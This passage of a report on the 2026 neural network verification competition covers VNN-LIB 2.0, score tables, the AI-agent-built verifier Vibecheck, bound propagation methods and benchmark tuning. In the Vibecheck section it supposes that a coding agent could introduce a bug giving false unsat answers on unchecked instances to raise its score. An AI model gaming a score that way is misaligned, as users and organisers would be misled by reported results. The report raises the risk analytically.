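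VNN-LIB 2.0 also has no format for proof certificates, so a verifier can conform fully to the standard and still answer unsat without giving any evidence. Roy and colleagues have received proposals for a certificate format and for queries about a network's derivatives, but neither is part of the standard. The formal semantics does make it possible to state exactly what a certificate for an unsat answer has to prove.

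## The 2026 competition and the record of progress since 2020

The 2026 contest was the first to use VNN-LIB 2.0 and the largest so far. Eleven teams entered 13 tools, and the organisers presented the results in Lisbon on 24 July. Ladner and colleagues list 30 benchmarks, 24 in the regular track and six in the extended track, with 3,618 instances in total. They include all 25 benchmarks from 2025 and five new ones.

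| Tool | Regular score (maximum 2,400) | Regular instances solved (of 3,373) | Extended score (maximum 600) |
|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 2344.0 | 3,164 | 600.0 |
| Vibecheck | 2278.6 | 3,108 | 574.0 |
| PyRAT | 1813.6 | 2,679 | 478.0 |
| NeuralSAT | 1725.5 | 2,637 | – |
| NNV | 1149.5 | 1,991 | 271.3 |
| CORA | 1055.5 | 1,776 | 158.0 |
| Bright | 1000.5 | 2,048 | – |
| n2v | 984.5 | 1,677 | 178.0 |
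| SuperSimple | 665.3 | 1,551 | – |
| ACT | 650.3 | 1,558 | – |
| nnenum | 489.3 | 1,378 | – |
| SobolBox | 450.8 | 559 | – |
| Agate | 0 | 254 | – |

α,β-CROWN had the top score, alone or jointly, on 21 of the 24 regular benchmarks. Vibecheck solved only 56 fewer instances. More than half of its 65-point deficit came from one benchmark on recognising traffic signs, whose networks restrict most weights to +1 and −1. α,β-CROWN found 36 counterexamples there and Vibecheck 22.

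A tool's ranking depends heavily on how many benchmarks it enters. Bright, a new tool from the University of Kent, supports only fully connected and convolutional ReLU networks and entered 11 regular benchmarks. It scored 1000.5 points on them, slightly more than PyRAT's 995.4, but PyRAT scored another 818 points on the other 13.

Agate scored zero because it lost more points than it earned on every benchmark it entered, and a benchmark score cannot fall below zero. On ACAS Xu, for example, it earned 850 points for 85 correct unsat answers and lost 6,900 for 46 wrong answers. If those 46 had come with valid counterexamples, its benchmark score would have been about 70. The bug that corrupted its counterexample files can explain most of its 955 errors, but not all. On cGAN, a benchmark of image generators, Agate gave 18 wrong answers on 21 instances. α,β-CROWN proved eight of the 21 unsat,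 so at most 13 can have a counterexample, and at least five of Agate's 18 answers would have been wrong even without the bug.

### VNN-LIB 2.0 in use

All 24 regular benchmarks came with queries in both versions of VNN-LIB. Four of the extended benchmarks came only in Version 2.0. Ladner and colleagues write that the tools could handle most of the 2.0 files and fell back to Version 1.0 when a file used constructs they did not support.

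A tool could therefore do well without reading Version 2.0. NeuralSAT came fourth with the same code as in 2025, before the new standard was released. The four benchmarks without a 1.0 version are a better test of support for Version 2.0. Each has 50 instances, and the table shows how many each tool solved.

| Benchmark | α,β-CROWN | Vibecheck | PyRAT | NNV | CORA | n2v |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
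| Adaptive cruise control | 50 | 49 | 49 | 19 | 0 | 39 |
| Isomorphic ACAS Xu | 50 | 38 | 40 | 0 | 32 | 0 |
| Monotonic ACAS Xu | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 47 | 0 |
| Smart turn multimodal | 50 | 50 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The other seven tools solved none of these instances. In the last two benchmarks, every solved instance was sat, so the tools only had to find counterexamples. The name of the isomorphic ACAS Xu benchmark suggests that it compares networks with the same graph but different weights, a comparison that Version 1.0 could not express. α,β-CROWN proved 46 of its instances unsat, PyRAT 40, Vibecheck 34 and CORA 28.

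PyRAT's developers credit their use of zonotopes, which describe the possible values in a network as sums of shared terms. If two networks receive the same input, the terms for that input appear in both outputs and can cancel when the verifier compares them, whereas plain intervals don't record that the outputs depend on the same input.

On the cruise control benchmark, α,β-CROWN got credit for 34 unsat answers, and Vibecheck and PyRAT each got credit for 17 sat answers. The benchmark has only 50 instances, and 34 plus 17 is 51, so at least one instance earned points for both answers. The new counterexample rule allows this when a counterexample misses the boundary slightly.

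Ladner and colleagues call the adoption of Version 2.0 a positive signal. This is fair for the benchmark writers, who converted nearly all their benchmarks within months of the release, but adoption among the tools is still partial. The organisers aim to move fully to Version 2.0 next year, after which developers would no longer be able to use an older version.

### Vibecheck, a verifier written with an AI agent

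Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak of Stony Brook University built Vibecheck in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, mostly using the model Opus 4.8. They call the tool "vibe-coded", which usually means that a person tells an AI what to build and lets it write most of the code.

Vibecheck combines many known methods, including bound propagation, zonotopes and an optimisation program for small cases. Wehbe and Bak call its fast branch and bound solver for graphics processors "maybe new". Vibecheck was one of five tools with no wrong answers in the regular track, where α,β-CROWN had one.

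The same two people also worked on nnenum, an older verifier from Bak's group. In 2026 nnenum solved 1,378 regular instances to Vibecheck's 3,108. Because nnenum runs on CPUs and was built mainly for ReLU networks, the scores aren't a clean comparison of human and AI programming. They do show that a small team can now replace years of work on a verifier within a few months, but this team was unusually expert. Bak has helped organise VNN-COMP for years and proposed several of its benchmarks, so Vibecheck's success doesn't mean that a newcomer could have done the same.

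The contest's public material suits this way of working, because an agent that changes a verifier needs to find out quickly whether the change helped. Most of the benchmarks were already public from 2025, and the organisers publish the scoring scripts and each tool's answers and running times for every instance. An agent can run a new version on these instances and see which ones it newly solves or no longer solves. It can check a sat answer by running the network on the counterexample in ONNX Runtime. It can also compare an unsat answer with the old results. The answer is wrong if another tool found a valid counterexample.

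These checks are weaker than the proof checker that the AI agents rewriting SAT solvers had for unsat answers. If no tool has ever found a counterexample to an instance, an agent could introduce a bug that produces false unsat answers there and earn a higher score. Vibecheck's 1,947 unsat answers look plausible mainly because α,β-CROWN, a separate program, gave 1,982, and the two had similar counts on nearly every benchmark. But both rely on similar bounds, so they could share a mistake.

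If public instances helped Vibecheck a lot, it should have done worse on new benchmarks. The results fit this, but only weakly:

| Benchmarks | Instances | α,β-CROWN solved | Vibecheck solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 from 2025 | 3,358 | 94.4% | 92.9% |
| 5 new | 260 | 91.5% | 84.6% |

The gap between the tools is 1.5 percentage points on the old benchmarks and 6.9 on the new ones. But the larger gap is only 18 instances, 12 of them from isomorphic ACAS Xu. *VNN-COMP'26 Call for Participation* (Wooding, 2026) set deadlines of 8 May for new benchmarks and 30 June for tools. Developers therefore had several weeks to work on the new benchmarks, and an agent can do a lot in that time.

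### How many instances are easy

Konstantin Kaulen of RWTH Aachen University entered SuperSimple to find out how well a minimal verifier performs. SuperSimple first searches for a counterexample with projected gradient descent. If it finds none, it computes bounds by two standard methods, the second more precise than the first. If the bounds don't settle the query, it returns "unknown". It never splits the problem into cases, and it ran without a graphics processor.

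SuperSimple solved 1,551 regular instances, 49 percent as many as α,β-CROWN. More than half of SuperSimple's total, 823 instances, came from safeNLP, a benchmark of small networks that classify sentences.

| Correct answers | α,β-CROWN | SuperSimple | SuperSimple's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| sat, safeNLP | 662 | 662 | 100% |
| sat, other benchmarks | 520 | 345 | 66% |
| unsat, safeNLP | 418 | 161 | 39% |
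| unsat, other benchmarks | 1,564 | 383 | 24% |

Most of the counterexamples in the contest are easy to find, while most of the proofs need more than simple bounds. A tool's total count combines the two, so it can be fairly high even if the tool proves very little. For instance, n2v solved more instances than SuperSimple, but 1,045 of its 1,677 answers were counterexamples (sat).

Kaulen suggests that a benchmark can no longer measure progress if the simple method solves nearly all of it. MalBeWare, a malware classification benchmark, fits this description because SuperSimple solved 149 of its 150 instances, one more than Vibecheck. On CORA's image benchmark, SuperSimple solved 147 instances, and no tool solved more than 152.

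At the other extreme, SuperSimple proved nothing on CIFAR-100, where α,β-CROWN proved 127 instances unsat. This is partly because the benchmark's developers removed images that a basic bound propagation method could verify, leaving few that a tool as simple as SuperSimple could prove.

Two benchmarks were meant to provide harder problems. ReluSplitter takes an old instance and rewrites its network so that it computes the same function but is more difficult to verify. Bounds often show that a particular ReLU is always active, and the verifier then never has to split on it. Suppose the input s of a ReLU is between 1 and 2, so that ReLU(s) = s. One can replace this node with

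1.5 + ReLU(s − 1.5) − ReLU(1.5 − s)

which also equals s, but now contains two ReLUs that may each be active or inactive. The idea is sound, but α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck both solved all 120 instances of this benchmark.

Challenging Certified Training was more successful. Kaulen trained six image classifiers with methods meant to make them robust and easier to verify, then ran α,β-CROWN on 60,000 robustness queries with a limit of 1,000 seconds each. It timed out on 2,994 queries, or 5 percent, though the rate for one of the six networks was 14 percent. For the contest he chose 60 queries of varying difficulty, including 18 that had timed out. α,β-CROWN solved 38 of the 60, Vibecheck solved 33, and no other tool solved more than 20.

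### Comparing one year with another

The contest has grown, though not steadily:

| Year | Tools | Benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 8 | 5 |
| 2021 | 12 | 9 |
| 2022 | 11 | 13 |
| 2023 | 7 | 14 |
| 2024 | 8 | 20 |
| 2025 | 7 | 25 |
| 2026 | 13 | 30 |

(For 2024, Illinois ECE's *Zhang team reaches new heights in neural network verification* gives 21 benchmarks rather than 20. In 2025 Kaulen and colleagues received eight tools, but one team withdrew during the evaluation.)

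The largest network in the competition had under a million parameters in 2020. By 2022 the largest was VGGNet16, with 138 million, and it is still the largest network for which the 2026 report gives a size.

A network's size is a poor guide to how difficult it is to verify. In 2026, α,β-CROWN solved all 18 VGGNet16 instances but only 123 of 200 on the vision transformers, which have at most 76,000 parameters. The networks in LSNC-ReLU, a benchmark on drone stability, are listed with only 275 parameters, yet PyRAT proved none of the 68 instances that α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck proved.

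The scores cannot show progress over time because they are relative to the best tool in the same year. If the best tool solves 50 of 100 instances and another solves 40, their scores are 100 and 80, and these stay the same if both tools solve twice as many the next year. The totals also depend on the number of benchmarks. α,β-CROWN's regular score rose from 1,567 in 2025 to 2,344 in 2026, but the maximum rose from 1,600 to 2,400, so its share of the maximum stayed at about 98 percent.

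Counts of solved instances are more informative, provided the instances stay the same. ACAS Xu comes closest to meeting this condition because its 45 networks and ten properties date from 2017. For one property, Reluplex needed 110 hours to verify 41 of the networks and timed out on the other four. In 2026, α,β-CROWN, Vibecheck and PyRAT each solved all 186 instances, including that property on all 45 networks, with a limit of 116 seconds per instance. The 2026 computers were also much more powerful, so better methods do not account for all of the speedup. Still, the earlier times ranged up to days, and many of these instances now take a few seconds.

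For the other benchmarks that VNN-COMP has reused, the 2026 results show how much is left to solve:

| Benchmark | Instances | α,β-CROWN | Vibecheck | NeuralSAT | PyRAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 186 | 186 | 186 | 183 | 186 |
| CIFAR-100 | 200 | 160 | 158 | 137 | 119 |
| TinyImageNet | 200 | 177 | 178 | 136 | 110 |
| VGGNet16 | 18 | 18 | 16 | 15 | 15 |

Comparing these figures with the original ones from 2022 would be misleading because the benchmarks have changed. The CIFAR-100 benchmark had four networks in 2022, but its developers have since kept only the two medium-sized ones. Early VGGNet16 queries left many pixels fixed, whereas some newer ones change all of them. VGGNet16 has kept its name, so someone who compares only the counts would miss this change.

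Time limits and hardware changed as well. A benchmark's time limits should total no more than six hours, but in 2026 LinearizeNN had 15 hours and the power grid benchmark ml4acopf had 11.5. PyRAT ran on a machine without a graphics processor in 2025 and on one with a graphics processor in 2026.

NeuralSAT's code did not change between the two years, so its results help compare them. It fell from second to fourth, largely because of penalties on safeNLP. Without these it would have scored about 1,815 points and narrowly beaten PyRAT for third place. A year-old verifier could thus still compete with every entrant except α,β-CROWN and the newcomer Vibecheck.

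A better comparison would run the old and new verifiers on the same machine and instances, as the SAT museum did for solvers. The competition reports make this easier by giving the exact version of each tool's code. Ladner and colleagues also suggest adding scored benchmarks designed to track progress from year to year.

### Graphics processors and better bounds

Verifiers have almost certainly improved since Reluplex, but the contest is only one of several possible causes. Graphics processors are another obvious candidate. The top eight tools in 2026 all ran on a machine with one, and the three tools whose developers chose a machine without one came ninth, eleventh and twelfth.

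This overstates the effect of graphics processors, because two of the three were SuperSimple, which is deliberately minimal, and SobolBox, which relies on sampling. ACT and Agate had graphics processors but came tenth and last. NNV was fifth, although it uses the graphics processor only for its statistical method. On small networks, ordinary processors are often enough. For example, nnenum solved every instance of LinearizeNN and 183 of 186 on ACAS Xu. Graphics processors probably matter most for large image classifiers, where a verifier has to compute bounds for many cases, each requiring a lot of arithmetic.

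Verifiers also needed methods that could use this hardware well. Ladner and colleagues report that, as in 2025, the best tools combine linear bound propagation on graphics processors with branch and bound. CROWN, a version of linear bound propagation, appeared at a machine learning conference in 2018, two years before the first VNN-COMP. Later versions made the bounds tighter.

α-CROWN, for example, adjusts the bounds to the query. Take the sum s = x0 − x1 from the example network, which lies between −1 and 0.5, and suppose a larger network computes

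z = ReLU(s) − 0.5·s

The query is whether z can be −0.1 or less. To get a lower bound, the verifier replaces ReLU(s) with a straight line that never lies above it. Any line α·s with α between 0 and 1 is allowed, so z is at least (α − 0.5)·s. The choice of α matters:

| α | Lower bound for z | Smallest value |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.5·s | −0.25, at s = 0.5 |
| 1 | 0.5·s | −0.5, at s = −1 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 |

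Only the last bound proves the query unsat, and it requires no splitting. A real network has thousands of such slopes. α-CROWN improves them step by step with gradients, much as one trains a network, so its developers could build on PyTorch and its GPU support.

β-CROWN extends this to branch and bound. In the case where the ReLU is active, z = 0.5·s and s is at least 0. If the verifier ignores the second condition, the smallest value is −0.5, at s = −1. Because s cannot be negative here, subtracting β·s for any β ≥ 0 gives another valid lower bound. With β = 0.5 this bound is 0, which closes the case. The verifier can again find β with gradients and doesn't need a separate linear solver.

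Other teams have adopted these ideas. SuperSimple uses auto_LiRPA, the α,β-CROWN team's open library for computing bounds. Bright implements similar methods in its own code, and Vibecheck optimises slopes in the style of α-CROWN. Clause learning and MiniSat spread among SAT solvers in a similar way. In both fields, a central idea predates the regular contests, which then gave other developers a strong reason to copy it.

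### One team's six wins

*Clip-and-Verify* (Zhou, Chavez et al.) lists α,β-CROWN as the winner of every VNN-COMP from 2021 to 2025, and the tool won again in 2026. According to Illinois ECE, the team began developing it in 2020, and in 2024 it came first on every benchmark in both tracks. One could therefore argue that most of the recorded progress since 2020 comes from one well-run project.

The team kept improving its tool, adding Clip-and-Verify in 2025. This method uses linear bounds to cut away parts of the input region that cannot contain a violation. For the example network, s lies between −1 and 0.5, where the line (s + 1)/3 is an upper bound for ReLU(s). If the query is y0 ≥ 0.4, then (s + 1)/3 must be at least 0.4, so x0 − x1 must be at least 0.2. Since x0 is at most 0.5 and x1 at least 0, this leaves only x0 from 0.2 to 0.5 and x1 from 0 to 0.3. The region shrinks to 18 percent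 of its original area before the verifier splits anything. Kaulen and colleagues include the developers' report that the method more than halved the total running time on some stability problems.

But other teams have narrowed the gap at times. Duong, Nguyen and Dwyer report that NeuralSAT came fourth at its first attempt in 2023 and second in 2024. Vibecheck then reached 97 percent of the regular score of the winner, α,β-CROWN, at its first attempt, and solved 92 percent of the regular instances. α,β-CROWN's published methods and open code helped make this possible, so its influence extends beyond its own results.

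The team also proposed or helped to propose seven of the 24 regular benchmarks in 2026. PyRAT averaged 54 points on these seven and 84 on the other 17, while α,β-CROWN averaged 92 and 100, so PyRAT was much further behind on the team's benchmarks. The team may tend to propose problems that its own methods handle well. Or its benchmarks may be harder for every verifier, since the team says it wants to encourage support for more complex networks. Vibecheck scored slightly more than α,β-CROWN on the seven benchmarks combined, which favours the second explanation.

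### Tuning to known benchmarks

On 22 of the 24 regular benchmarks, no tool solved more instances than α,β-CROWN. The exceptions are TinyImageNet, where Vibecheck solved one more, and the vision transformers, where ACT's perfect result is doubtful. Someone who can run only one verifier therefore probably loses little by choosing the winner. The tools may still complement each other, because two tools with the same count may have solved different instances.

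The results also come from developers who knew the benchmarks and could configure their tools for them. NNV's team, for example, chooses a different sequence of methods depending on the benchmark. A user with a new network has no such help, and Kaulen lists the difficulty of configuring the best verifiers as one of his reasons for entering SuperSimple. SuperSimple's results give a rough idea of what a non-expert can achieve with modest hardware, while those of Vibecheck and α,β-CROWN show what experts can achieve on problems they have prepared for. Results in most practical uses will fall between these.

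To limit tuning, the organisers required teams in 2025 to fix their tools' parameters before the final test instances became public, and in 2026 VNN-COMP again asked benchmark proposers for a way to generate instances from a random seed. Neither measure prevents tuning to a benchmark as a whole, and Ladner and colleagues list less tuning among their ideas for future contests. The simplest test would be to run each tool with a single configuration on a benchmark its developers have never seen.
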